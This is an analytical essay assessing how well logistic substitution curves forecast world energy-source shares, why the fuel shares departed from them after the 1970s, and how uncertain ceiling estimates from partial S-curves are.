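The pandemic reduced oil use in 2020, but later figures show the same pattern. Under the Energy Institute's new method, which includes hydropower in the total, oil's share was about 34 percent in 2024, coal's 28 and gas's 25. The IEA, which also counts traditional firewood, put oil just under 30 percent that year, its lowest share in half a century. The run to 2030 ends with oil and coal at a combined 9 percent, but their share is still about 60 percent.

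The forecasts had much larger errors than the backcasts. The backcast from 1920 missed gas's share by about 7 percentage points after fifty years, while the real forecast missed it by 28 points after only 26. The backcast therefore made the method look far more accurate at forecasting than it was.

The forecast for new energy sources has held up better. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had Solfus reaching 1 percent of the world total in 2000. According to *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024), Marchetti later moved this to the mid-2020s. Solar energy reached 1 percent between the two dates, in about 2019, forty years after the report. Geothermal energy remains well below 1 percent, and fusion supplies no energy.

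Solar energy is now growing much faster than Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed. Its rise from 1 to 3 percent in five years implies a slope of about 0.2 a year, three times that of Solfus. This pace may not last, since they found that new energy sources often slow down at about 2 or 3 percent. But by 2029, when their fifty-year forecast period ends, solar energy will probably be too large to call negligible. Wind power, which the forecast did not mention, already supplies slightly more than solar.

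### Comparison with simpler and rival forecasts

A large error doesn't necessarily mean that a method is bad, since the period may have been hard to forecast. One way to check is to compare the curves with a no-change forecast, in which every fuel keeps its 1974 share. Another is to compare them with forecasts that other researchers made at the time.

The main study by IIASA's own energy program produced rival projections, using large computer models to balance energy supply and demand in seven world regions. In the results, described in *Two Global Scenarios* (Chant, 1981), world energy use rose from 8.2 terawatt-years a year in 1975 to 22.4 in 2030 in the Low scenario and 35.7 in the High one. (A terawatt-year is the energy that a trillion watts supply in a year, or about 31.5 exajoules.) Chant stressed that neither scenario was a prediction or the program's most likely future. They are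 still useful for comparison because they show what analysts at the same institute thought was plausible.

The study disagreed with the logistic curves about coal. IIASA's *Energy in a finite world*, a short account of the study, says that the researchers expected the world to move through 2030 from cheap, clean oil and gas to dearer and dirtier unconventional sources. The program's scenario tables gave coal a growing share in 2000. With hydropower removed, the comparison for that year is:

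| Forecast for 2000 | Oil (percent) | Coal (percent) | Gas (percent) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curves | 25 | 10 | 52 | 21 |
| 1974 shares unchanged | 51 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| IIASA Low scenario | 37 | 31 | 20 | 4 |
| IIASA High scenario | 37 | 31 | 19 | 5 |
| Actual | 42 | 27 | 24 | |

The average error for the logistic curves is (17 + 17 + 28)/3, or about 21 percentage points. Keeping the 1974 shares gives (9 + 2 + 5)/3, or about 5. The result holds when hydropower is included. Devezas and colleagues include it and give actual shares of about 37 percent for oil and 25 percent each for coal and gas, which makes the curves' average error 18 points. By 2020 the error had grown to 28 points for the curves and 8 points for the unchanged shares.

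Assuming no change from 1920 onward would have done far worse than the logistic backcast, so that rule is not always better. The shares moved a great deal between 1920 and 1974 and much less afterward. A forecaster in 1979 could not have known whether the large shifts would continue, but using the logistic model meant assuming that they would.

The scenarios did well on shares in 2000, but this is weak evidence for the program's computer models. Will Keepin, a visiting researcher at IIASA, found that he could reproduce the supply results almost exactly with a hand calculator and a few of the input assumptions. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) cites this as a warning against complicated models. The analysts judged coal well, with little help from the model, but their judgment about nuclear power was much worse in the long run. Even in the Low scenario, nuclear power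 supplies 23 percent of the world's energy in 2030, mostly from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. In 2024 it supplied about 5 percent, almost none of it from breeders.

Total energy use was also hard to forecast. For 2000, the Low scenario gave 13.6 terawatt-years and the High scenario 16.8, which were 9 and 35 percent above the actual figure of about 12.5. World use in 2024 was between 19 and 21 terawatt-years, depending on how one counts, so the Low scenario's 22.4 for 2030 looks quite plausible. Marchetti and Nakicenovic avoided this problem by forecasting only each energy source's share of the total.

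American forecasters did worse. Craig and his co-authors reviewed forecasts of total US energy use in 2000, for which their main comparison uses an actual figure of about 103 exajoules (Berkeley Lab gives 105). The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo extrapolated growth of 3.6 percent a year and reached 201 exajoules. A 1975 revision lowered this only to 172. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast 168, though they assumed energy prices close to the actual ones. Most forecasters underestimated how much energy Americans would save through greater efficiency.

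These are errors in a level, so they are not directly comparable with errors in shares. But the relative errors show that forecasting shares was not easy. The worst American forecast was 1.95 times the actual figure. The logistic forecast for gas in 2000 was 2.2 times the actual share, and the forecast for coal was little more than a third of coal's actual share.

The physicist Amory Lovins came closest to America's total energy use, in a 1976 scenario meant to show that the country could manage with much less energy than planners expected. But he overestimated the share from renewables, which he put at 26 percent in 2000 when it was about 7 percent. Some of the accurate totals were lucky. A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a Washington research organization, got American energy use in 1980 about right because it underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated it in the 1970s.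 Its medium forecast for 2000 was 141 exajoules, 37 percent too high.

Many energy forecasters also expected the world to leave fossil fuels sooner than it did. *Thirty-five years of long-run energy forecasting*, a review of 116 scenarios, found that forecasters had become less optimistic about such a change since 1970, largely as they lost confidence in nuclear power. The logistic forecast, by contrast, gave fossil fuels 87 percent of the market in 2000, close to the actual 93 percent, but divided that share among them very badly. The total was close mainly because Marchetti and Nakicenovic had assumed modest figures for nuclear power and Solfus.

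By the 2000s, official forecasts projected much less change. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2006* projected that fossil fuels would go from 80 percent of world energy demand in 2004 to 81 percent in 2030, with coal's share rising slightly. By the IEA's count, fossil fuels still supplied about 80 percent in 2024.

### When the data left the curves

Researchers give different dates for the break. Devezas and colleagues place it in the mid-1980s, when the shares became nearly flat, but elsewhere in the same article they describe the shares as stable since the mid-1970s. They also quote the energy researcher Vaclav Smil, who wrote in 2000 that many forces had begun to reshape the system after 1973. Modis dates the first departures to as early as the mid-1960s, especially for coal and gas. He notes that H. B. Stewart pointed out the flattening in 1989, more than ten years before Smil.

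Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a break. A share can drift away from its line while it is still changing, and the drift becomes obvious only when the share stops changing. Coal is the clearest example. A straight logit line from coal's 29 percent share in 1974 to the forecast 10 percent in 2000 falls by 0.050 a year.

| Year | Coal on the line (percent) | Actual coal share (percent) | Gap (points) |
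|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| 1980 | 23 | 29 | 6 |
| 1985 | 19 | 31 | 12 |
| 1990 | 16 | 29 | 13 |
| 2000 | 10 | 27 | 17 |

Coal's share therefore diverged from the forecast almost as soon as the fitted data ended. The choice of statistics changes the gap but doesn't remove it. The IPCC's *A1 Scenarios* put coal at 25 percent of the world's energy in 1990, using a broader count of energy that lowers the share of every commercial fuel. Someone looking at the chart in 1980 could reasonably have called a gap of 6 points a temporary disturbance, especially so soon after an oil crisis, but this was harder to defend by 1985.

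Modis's earlier date could still be right. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had data up to 1974 and thought the fit to history was perfect, so any departures in the 1960s must have looked small to them. Modis could compare the same years with what came later. In hindsight the drift belongs to a longer trend, but forecasters may not have been able to see that at the time.

Oil is the most confusing case. Modis says it was the only one of the four main energy sources to follow the model, except for persistent departures in the fifteen years up to 2020. Devezas and his co-authors give a forecast of 25 percent for 2000 and an actual share of 37 percent, nearly one and a half times the forecast. They used Marchetti's chart from 1977 and Modis used one from 1987, so the forecast lines may differ. The gap between 25 and 37 percent also takes up only about 6 percent of the chart's height on the logit scale,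 roughly half as much as the gaps for coal and gas in 2000.

The group and its followers were slow to accept that the curves had failed. According to Modis, supporters of the method generally expected the departures to disappear, and work from IIASA kept the model unchanged as late as 2002. This expectation had some basis. In the 1979 report, the largest disturbance in the American data was an unexplained rise in oil's share that began around 1920, and the old trend resumed in 1940. Marchetti and Nakicenovic took this as evidence that the system had a memory. If the disturbance that began after 1974 had lasted as long, coal would have returned to its trend line by the mid-1990s. Instead the gap kept growing and reached 26 percentage points by 2020.

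## Why the energy pattern broke: explanations since 1989

By the 1990s the world's fuel shares had clearly departed from Marchetti's lines, and researchers disagreed about why. Marchetti's followers expected the shares to return to the lines. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil thought that prices, governments and new techniques had changed the system. Tessaleno Devezas and his co-authors thought that forecasters had overlooked a competitor, energy efficiency. These explanations differ on when and in which countries the shares should have flattened, so we can check them against the record, which mostly supports Smil's, although some of the causes he named came too late to have contributed.

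### Waiting for the lines to resume

Before the shares flattened, Marchetti and Nakicenovic had already addressed departures from the trend, writing in 1979 that "all perturbations are reabsorbed elastically without influencing the trend" (quoted by Devezas and colleagues). On this view, an oil embargo might push a fuel's share off its trend line for some years, but the share would then return to the level the trend had reached by that time. In 2002 Nakicenovic still described the competition between fuels as having regular dynamics and fairly simple rules, next to a chart whose data ended in the early 1990s. Looking back in 2006, Marchetti called his idea "extremely fruitful" in energy.

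If something were pulling a share back toward the line, its distance from the line would stop growing and then shrink. Coal's distance instead grew by roughly 0.05 a year on the logit scale between 1974 and 2020, about as fast as the line fell, so coal's share stayed about the same.

In *An energy agenda for the future*, Hugh Stewart (1989) compared energy-growth projections from the 1970s and 1980s with later growth and found the usual projection methods unsatisfactory. After examining national energy growth over a longer period, he proposed that it follows a steady trend with a long wave on top. On this view, the 1970s slowdown, which had looked odd, was an ordinary low stretch of the wave, and growth could be expected to recover.

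Stewart's article deals with total energy use, and slow growth in the total doesn't by itself explain why shares stopped moving. It could slow substitution indirectly, because people mostly switch fuels when they buy new equipment. Suppose 3 percent of equipment wears out each year. When energy use grows by 5 percent a year, as it did in the decade before 1973, new equipment is about 8 percent of the stock each year. When growth is 2 percent, the average over the next quarter century, new equipment is only 5 percent. That might slow substitution by a little over a third, but gas gained share at less than a fifth of the forecast pace. The slopes also didn't change in the 1930s, when the Depression cut energy use. And a fifty-year wave should have turned upward by about 2000, but American energy use has been roughly level since then.

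IIASA researchers kept using logistic substitution curves to describe the past after they had apparently stopped trusting them to predict a single future. In 1995 Nakicenovic published the results of a joint study by IIASA and the World Energy Council, an international organization of energy companies and institutions, which contained six scenarios instead of one forecast. One had ample oil and gas, another had a return to coal, and a third had nuclear and renewable energy quickly driving out fossil fuels. A return to coal is impossible in the logistic substitution model because a declining fuel keeps declining. In *Long-Term Energy Futures*, Grübler (1999) summarized the study and stressed the role of technological change in responding to long-term uncertainties.

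### Prices and governments after 1973

Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system's dynamics. He suggested five causes for the flat shares: the worldwide resurgence of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the end of Japan's economic boom, the collapse of the Soviet Union, and China's surprising gains in efficiency. The shares had already been nearly flat for several years when the Japanese boom ended around 1990 and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. China's gains in efficiency reduced its need for coal, which would have moved coal's world share toward Marchetti's line.

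Oil prices fit the timing much better. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, traces the slowdown in world energy growth to OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, which quintupled the price of oil within months, beginning in October 1973. Oil's share of the world's commercial energy, including hydropower, fell from about 48 percent in 1973 to about 39 percent in 1985. The price then fell by half in 1986, and oil's share stayed within one or two percentage points of its 1985 level until 2000, whereas a logistic decline would have continued.

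Governments contributed directly to the largest error, the one for gas. In 1975 the European Community restricted the use of gas in power stations because officials thought gas was too scarce to burn for electricity, and an American law of 1978 did much the same for new plants. Congress repealed most of that law in 1987, and the Community withdrew its directive in 1991. Gas's share of Britain's electricity then rose from almost nothing in 1990 to about 40 percent in 2000. American power stations also turned to gas, mostly after 2000. These laws explain only part of the error, since gas's share of the world's energy has risen by only about three percentage points since 2000.

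Governments also promoted coal. President Jimmy Carter's National Energy Plan of 1977 aimed to raise American coal production by about two-thirds by 1985. It also included a chart of one fuel succeeding another, much like Marchetti's, which Gross and Needham (2026) reproduce in *Toward a New Energy History*. The two historians object that Marchetti's picture leaves out politics and values. Nuclear power supports their objection, since France, Italy and Austria could all buy the same kinds of reactor but only France runs any today. Gross and Needham also write that Marchetti's transitions needed only time and the right price. This overlooks what he found most remarkable, that the curves had stayed smooth through large swings in price.

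Modis dates the first departures from the pattern to before 1973, which is a problem for any explanation that starts with that year's OPEC price shock. The shock may still have turned a minor misfit into a lasting one.

The stall in nuclear construction explains less of the forecast's error than it might seem to. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, recalls that the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2000; the country had fewer than 100. By the energy crisis of 1979 to 1981, according to Smil (2011), France was the only nation seriously pursuing a nuclear future, although Japan also kept building reactors. But Marchetti and Nakicenovic had assumed less nuclear growth than the industry planned, and their assumed nuclear share of world energy for 2000 was about right, so their large errors for coal, oil and gas in that year must have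 other causes. After 2000 nuclear power did fall far behind their assumption, but correcting for this makes the forecast worse, because gas in their model takes whatever share the other sources leave. Replacing their assumed 19 percent for nuclear power in 2020 with the actual 5 percent raises the forecast for gas from 63 to 77 percent, while the actual share of gas was 27 percent.

### Coal in Asia

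China has burned about half of the world's coal in recent years, much of it in power stations. The effect on coal's share of world energy is easy to misread. The table's figures are rounded from BP's statistics, which include hydropower.

| Share (percent) | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world energy use | 11 | 26 |
| Coal's share of energy in China | 70 | 57 |
| Coal's share of energy in the rest of the world | 20 | 17 |
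| Coal's share of energy in the whole world | 25 | 27 |

Coal's share fell in both China and the rest of the world, but its global share rose because China, which depends on coal, grew much faster. The logistic substitution model treats the world as a single market, so it cannot represent this. Fitting each country separately could avoid the problem, but the national forecasts of 1979 also did badly.

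Asia's growth cannot explain the first 25 years of the error. Coal's share outside China was roughly 24 percent in 1974 and 20 percent in 2000. It would have reached about 8 percent by 2000 if it had fallen at the forecast rate. So coal's decline outside China had already become very slow before China's boom reversed the world trend.

The same effect may continue. Smil (2019), in *What we need to know about the pace of decarbonization*, expects poorer countries to use any available energy source to raise living standards, as China did. He cites an Indian government study in which the country's energy use grows almost fivefold between 2012 and 2047, with coal as the main fuel.

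### Fuels with separate uses

Marchetti's comparison of fuels with brands of soap assumes that one fuel can replace another. Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff (1997), in *Technology substitution in the energy market*, tested the logistic approach on data from different countries and found that the fit had worsened in recent decades. They got better results by modeling competition between electric and non-electric forms of the energy that reaches final users. This makes sense because a household with electric heating can use power from either coal or gas, but a driver with a gasoline engine cannot use either fuel.

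Separate uses may also explain why the model worked until about 1973. Before then, oil could replace coal for most purposes in ships, locomotives, home furnaces and factories, and by 1973 it had done so in most rich countries. When the price of oil rose, users gave it up where they had an alternative. Oil generated about a quarter of the world's electricity in 1973, about 8 percent in 2000 and less than 3 percent in recent years. Few drivers, shipping companies or airlines had an alternative, and transport's share of oil consumption rose from about 45 percent in 1973 to about 65 percent in the late 2010s.

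Transport became a locked segment, a term Modis credits to Fisher and Pry. Smil attributes this to energy density. Diesel fuel holds 12,600 watt-hours per kilogram, nearly 50 times as much as the best widely used batteries, which hold about 260. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, which greatly narrows the gap for cars but leaves it very wide for ships and long-distance aircraft. If this explanation is right, oil's share should fall faster as electric cars spread. They made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024.

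Historians often argue more broadly that new sources of energy add to old ones. Gross and Needham write that new energies almost never wholly replace old ones. Smil's figures support them. The world's use of wood and crop residues roughly doubled during the twentieth century, and coal output is more than eight times what it was in 1900. These figures do not contradict Marchetti, who had pointed out that a fuel can lose market share while its output grows. Wood and other traditional fuels fell from about half of the world's energy in 1900 to about a tenth a century later, a slow but real substitution. The flat market shares since the 1980s are much better evidence against him than the growth in tonnage.

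### Efficiency as a missing competitor

Devezas and colleagues tried to keep the model by changing its list of competing energy sources. They first combined oil and gas, because companies extract both with similar technology and often move both through pipes, and because the ratio between their shares had been fairly constant. This made the pattern up to 1974 more regular, with each source dominating for about a century, but the shares still flattened afterward.

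They then added energy efficiency. A better window saves energy that somebody would otherwise have to supply, so they treated the saving as an energy source. They measured efficiency by economic output per unit of energy, which rose by about 45 percent worldwide between 1970 and 2000. They divided each fossil fuel's share by the improvement since a starting year, 1960 for the world, and credited the difference to efficiency. If output per unit of energy has improved by a factor of 1.5, a fuel with 45 percent of the market counts as 30 percent, and efficiency counts as the other 15.

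On their chart, the regular pattern returns. Coal, oil and gas lose share again, and efficiency rises where Marchetti had expected gas and nuclear power to rise. The timing also fits, since American output per unit of energy improved by only 0.1 percent a year before 1970 but by about 2 percent a year from 1976 to 1986, as the fuel shares flattened.

The correction doesn't make the original forecasts accurate. Applying the factor of 1.45 to the shares for 2000 gives oil 29 percent, close to the forecast of 25. But coal gets 19 percent, nearly double its forecast, and gas drops to 17, even further from the forecast of 52. Efficiency gets 29 percent. The corrected shares therefore show a different substitution from the one Marchetti predicted, as Devezas and colleagues accept.

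Much of the regularity also comes from the arithmetic. If the actual fuel shares stay constant and efficiency improves steadily, every corrected fossil share must fall smoothly, whatever is happening in the energy market. Suppose fossil fuels hold 90 percent of the market and efficiency improves by 2 percent a year. Efficiency's share is then 9 percent after 5 years, 16 after 10, 30 after 20 and 50 after 40. It grows fastest at the beginning, whereas a new competitor on a logistic curve starts slowly. The fitted curves also run through official American projections up to 2020, which assumed nearly constant fuel shares and improvements of about 2 percent a year. Some of the data in the 2008 article by Devezas and colleagues were therefore projections for years still to come. The actual improvement was closer to 1.5 percent a year.

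Devezas and colleagues' treatment of efficiency has two further problems: the starting year and the way efficiency takes its share. IIASA researchers had long reported that American energy use per dollar of output, with wood included, had fallen by about 1 percent a year since the nineteenth century. Counting savings at that rate from 1860 would give efficiency more than half of the American market by 1960 and spoil the close fit of the original curves. Devezas and colleagues avoid this by treating energy use per dollar as roughly constant in the few decades before the 1970s. In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's model, a newcomer gains share from the fuel whose share is calculated as the remainder, while the declining fuels continue on their trend lines. Devezas and colleagues instead reduce coal, oil and gas by the same proportion, which in effect replaces the model's central rule.

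The basic objection to the efficiency explanation is that saving energy reduces total energy use without necessarily changing each fuel's share. Better insulation saves oil in one house, gas in another, and coal at the power station that supplies a third house. Efficiency would explain the flat shares only if it had saved more of the fuels that were gaining share than of those losing it, which Devezas and colleagues do not show.

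Their second method forecast when the energy mix would reach given shares. They fitted an equation that gives the year as a function of three shares (coal, oil with gas, and renewables with nuclear power), then looked for mixes whose calculated year lay in the future. Without the efficiency correction, renewables and nuclear power would reach 30 percent in 2034 and 60 percent in 2100. With it, they would reach those levels in 2014 and 2040. Their actual share in 2014 was about 14 percent. Dividing the fossil shares by 1.65 and rescaling the total to 100 raises it only to about 21 percent.

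### Repairs and testability

Modis rejects the efficiency correction because it depends on estimates of world economic output, which he considers unreliable, and because his forecast of total energy use already includes any savings. He groups oil with coal, since both are heavy polluters and both are losing share. The alternative is to group oil with gas because of how companies extract them. Both groupings are sensible and give fairly straight lines.

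Six energy sources can be sorted into groups in 203 ways, and a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that looks logistic. Modis says openly that he was looking for "combinations that will yield straight-line (logistic) behavior". A straight line found this way describes the data but is hardly evidence that a law produced them.

The two versions Modis published also show that such repairs can fail. In the first, with data to 2017, he grouped gas with hydropower and forecast that wind, solar and other renewables would supply 5.4 percent of the world's energy in 2050. The world passed that level in 2020. In the second, with data to 2020, he treated gas and hydropower separately and forecast 28 percent for 2050. BP had restated its statistics between the two versions, and his first forecast started too low, at 1.1 percent for 2018, when BP had already counted more than 3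 percent for 2017. Even so, the charge that the model is untestable is too strong for any single version. The general claim that energy follows logistic substitution is harder to test, because its defenders can answer each failure with a new list of competitors.

Modis also limits his forecasts to "natural" conditions. He thinks that poor government decisions cause only short-lived deviations and that only unprecedented events, such as major wars or working fusion power, would break his curves. It helps that he named these exceptions in advance. But Marchetti and Nakicenovic had counted the curves' survival through two world wars as evidence for the law, so a defender can't easily blame a future war for a failed forecast.

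A defender could reply that scientists often save a good theory by adding something they had missed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations had put it. Efficiency is also real, and people can measure it without looking at fuel shares. But the astronomers' addition produced a precise new prediction, whereas Devezas and colleagues leave the next energy source unspecified. They say that the logistic pattern would continue if some mix of renewables and nuclear power reached about 30 percent of the market around 2050. Marchetti said that the only reason to accept a law is that it passes every sort of test, and by that standard his own version has failed.

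The group had a better defence in its own theory. In Peterka's equation of 1977, the speed of a substitution depends on the difference in cost between the competing technologies. OPEC's price increase made oil-fired electricity more expensive than coal-fired electricity in many places, so the slopes should have changed after 1973. Peterka published the equation before the forecasts failed, so it was not invented to excuse them. But a forecaster who relies on it has to predict the costs of competing fuels for decades ahead, which Marchetti had designed his method to avoid.

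## How much an unfinished curve reveals about its ceiling

Marchetti's energy shares had a ceiling of 100 percent by definition, so his energy forecasts went wrong for other reasons. For cars and air traffic, he and Nakicenovic had to estimate the ceiling from unfinished curves, and most of their estimates were far too low. Other researchers have since measured the accuracy of such estimates using simulated curves, old data on telephones and music CDs, and epidemics. Before growth has clearly slowed, a wide range of ceilings fits the data about equally well. Even after it slows, the estimate depends on which S-curve the forecaster picks.

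### Two curves that start alike

Two logistic curves can both start at 1 and have a growth rate of 0.3 a year, even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 15 | 48 | 83 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 |
| 30 | 99 | 890 |

The curves differ by 3 percent after five years and 17 percent after ten, then separate quickly. In the logistic equation, relative growth is r(1 − W/K), so the ceiling K affects the data only through the fraction W/K. When W is 5 percent of its ceiling, relative growth has slowed from 30 percent a year to 28.5 percent. If each yearly figure has a typical error of 5 percent, growth calculated from two neighboring years has an error of about 7 percentage points, which easily hides a slowdown of 1.5 points.

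The problem is worse because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate. Suppose the true curve is the one with a ceiling of 100, and the forecaster has the first ten years of data. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and a growth rate of 0.284 also starts at 1, meets the true curve again in year 10, and never differs from it by more than about 5 percent in between. A small error in the growth rate is therefore enough to hide a tenfold error in the ceiling.

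### Errors measured by simulation

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty in a fitted ceiling by inventing curves with known ceilings, adding random errors, hiding the later part of each curve, and fitting the rest. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 such fits, made under many different conditions, and the look-up tables based on them. A forecaster who knows the size of the errors in the data and the portion of the curve the data cover can look up the likely error in the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling will be below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

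The confidence level is uncertain. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives 95 percent for what seems to be the same case. He warns that forecasters often quote an error without a confidence level. An error of "plus or minus 10 percent" usually means 68 percent confidence, so the actual value should fall outside that range about one time in three.

Pearl and Reed's forecast of the American population roughly meets the rule's conditions. Their data covered 47 percent of the fitted curve, and errors in census counts are well below 10 percent. A 20 percent margin around their ceiling of 197 million gives a range of 158 to 237 million. The population passed the top of that range in the mid-1980s and reached 331 million in 2020.

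Another practical weakness of the rule is that the forecaster can't observe how much of the curve the data cover and has to calculate it from the ceiling, which is the number in doubt. In 1977 the number of cars in Japan was 94 percent of Marchetti's ceiling, so by the rule the likely error was small, but Japan then had only 32 percent of the cars it has now.

Underestimates of this kind are common even in simulations, where the data do come from an S-curve. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated 10,000 series of 50 yearly points each. When the data stopped at 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 40 percent of the true value, and half of the estimates fell between 20 and 55 percent. A forecaster with the median estimate would think the process was one-eighth complete when it was one-twentieth complete.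 The estimated midpoint was seven years away, when the true one was ten. The bias disappeared only when the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve. The estimated growth rate was about right throughout.

Those results came from a fitting method that suited the simulated errors. Wagenvoort also tried the common method of minimizing squared errors in the raw numbers. The median estimate was then somewhat better, at 70 percent of the true ceiling, but half of the estimates ranged from one-fifth of the ceiling to twenty times it.

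Modis had noticed the same bias toward low ceilings in his own work, which by 2007 included between 15,000 and 20,000 fits to real data. He corrected for it by fitting each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling that seemed reasonable. Even so, ten years later his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low. When two critics published the error, he replied that it was smaller than the error the tables allowed for and blamed bad luck. The first point is fair, but an error in the direction of a known bias is less likely to be luck alone.

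Wagenvoort's correction is more systematic. He simulates new curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far their estimated ceilings fall short of the true ones, and scales the original estimate up by that amount. In simulations of curves that had reached 5 percent of their ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true value, but half of the estimates still ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling. The correction works only if the errors in real data behave like the simulated ones, and Wagenvoort calls his applications to solar power and electric cars exploratory.

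### When the curve is not a single logistic

Modis used the look-up tables to estimate the error in his forecast of world energy use. He fitted one logistic curve to the data from 1860 to 2020 and found it 62 percent complete, with a midpoint in 2005. According to the tables, the error was 14 percent for the ceiling and six years for the midpoint, with 90 percent confidence. His yearly forecasts imply a ceiling of about 950 exajoules a year, which gives a range of roughly 820 to 1,080 for the ceiling.

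This range is correct only if world energy use follows one logistic curve. The simulated data always came from such a curve, so the tables measure how much noise disturbs the fit and leave out the possibility that growth will follow some other path. Modis himself saw what could be two or three smaller logistic curves in the energy data, but fitted a single one because he thought it would give more reliable long-term forecasts. If he had fitted the last of the smaller curves, he would have had a different ceiling with its own error range, and the tables don't help a forecaster choose between the two. The tables would also have given a small error for the false ceiling on American cars in 1930.

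As in his forecasts of market shares, Modis assumes that "natural" conditions continue, including every kind of event that happened during the years of data. But the size and timing of such events also matter. Energy use has always grown fast in some countries, but China's growth after 2000 was large enough to change the world total. The Energy Institute's figure for 2023 was 620 exajoules under the older counting method, a level Modis had forecast for 2025. Revisions to the statistics explain part of the difference, and three years are too few to judge a forecast for 2050.

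### Epidemics that slow without stopping

Many epidemics start, slow and end within months, which makes them useful for testing S-curve forecasts. In March 2020, people watched daily Covid-19 case counts for a bend in the curve. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, showed why a bend was not enough to predict a peak.

In their model, a lockdown moves people out of circulation at one rate, and people return to circulation, or ignore the rules, at another. The fraction in circulation eventually settles at a constant level. In one of their examples, each infected person at first infects 0.425 others a day, and 2.1 percent of infected people recover or die each day. Cases therefore grow at a rate of 0.404 a day and double in less than two days. The lockdown eventually leaves about 10 percent of people in circulation, which lowers new infections to 0.043 a day per infected person.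 That is still higher than the 0.021 rate of recovery and death, so cases keep growing at 0.022 a day and double about once a month. The curve bends sharply, but cases don't peak until the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

A slightly stricter lockdown would have produced a similar bend followed by a decline. Castro and colleagues point out that a logistic or Gompertz curve cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. Nakicenovic's curve for air traffic had the same problem.

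Castro and colleagues fitted their own model to Spanish data up to 29 March and found a 26 percent chance that the epidemic would peak under the existing lockdown. It peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the low probability may have been reasonable for the earlier rules. Three weeks after the peak, the model's predicted dates for active cases falling below 1,000 still spanned about three months. Fitting the model to simulated data without errors also produced a wide range of forecasts, partly because the method allowed for errors of unknown size.

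Studies of other outbreaks suggest that estimates of final size usually settle only after the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted an S-curve to the second wave of SARS in Toronto, which reached its turning point on 24 May 2003. Data up to 25 May gave an estimated final total of 223 cases. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271, and from 2 June onward it stayed close to 249. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* likewise found that the estimated final size of the Zika outbreak in Brazil settled once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

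There are exceptions. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast finished on 10 April 2022 that correctly put the turning point on 13 April, though that was only three days ahead.

### Asymmetric curves

The second half of a logistic curve mirrors the first, but growth in the real world may slow earlier or later than that. Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, for instance, let the pressure to imitate other buyers change as a product spreads, which moves the point of fastest growth. They tried the model on four medical innovations. A common way to allow for asymmetry is the Bertalanffy-Richards equation, which adds a constant β to the logistic:

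dW/dt = rW[1 − (W/K)^β]

When β is 1, this is the logistic equation. With smaller values, growth slows earlier and the curve takes longer to approach its ceiling. As β approaches zero, the curve tends toward a Gompertz curve.

The choice matters most when the data cover only the beginning. Suppose a quantity was growing by 30 percent a year when its level was 1, and by 25 percent a year when its level was 10. Each curve can match both facts exactly, but they imply very different ceilings:

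| Curve | Point of fastest growth (percent of ceiling) | Relative growth | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50 | r(1 − W/K) | 55 |
| Bertalanffy-Richards with β = 2/3 | 46 | r[1 − (W/K)^(2/3)] | 109 |
| Gompertz | 37 | b ln(K/W), with b constant | 1,000,000 |

If a quantity follows a logistic curve, a fall in its growth rate from 30 to 25 percent means that it has already reached a noticeable fraction of its ceiling. The same fall is almost no evidence of where the ceiling is if the quantity follows a Gompertz curve, because growth on that curve slows from the start.

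Wagenvoort compiled data on 120 technologies and found that their growth was typically asymmetric, with β close to 2/3. Grübler attributed lopsided curves to missing competitors, but Wagenvoort suggests that aggregation can also produce them. If several technologies or countries each follow a logistic curve but start at different times and grow at different speeds, their average can look like a Gompertz curve. A curve chosen to fit the world total may therefore be the wrong one for every country in it.

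The forecaster also has to decide which quantity the S-curve describes. In Modis's (2007) example, if Microsoft's yearly revenue follows an S-curve, it levels off at a ceiling. If the company's total revenue since its founding follows one, yearly revenue peaks and then falls toward zero. Modis thought the total might be about half complete and favored the second forecast, unless the company changed in a major way. Microsoft's yearly revenue was about $51 billion at the time and about $282 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, more than three times as much after inflation. Its move into cloud computing may count as the major change he had in mind, but no one could have predicted that move from the revenue figures available in 2007.

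### Good fits and good forecasts

Modis argues that a forecaster with no independent reason to expect logistic growth can still infer it from a good fit to a large section of the curve. When he suggested to Marchetti that anything that grows would fit a logistic, Marchetti replied, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took this as a joke, but if nearly every kind of growth fits the curve, a good fit is weak evidence that a logistic law governs the growth.

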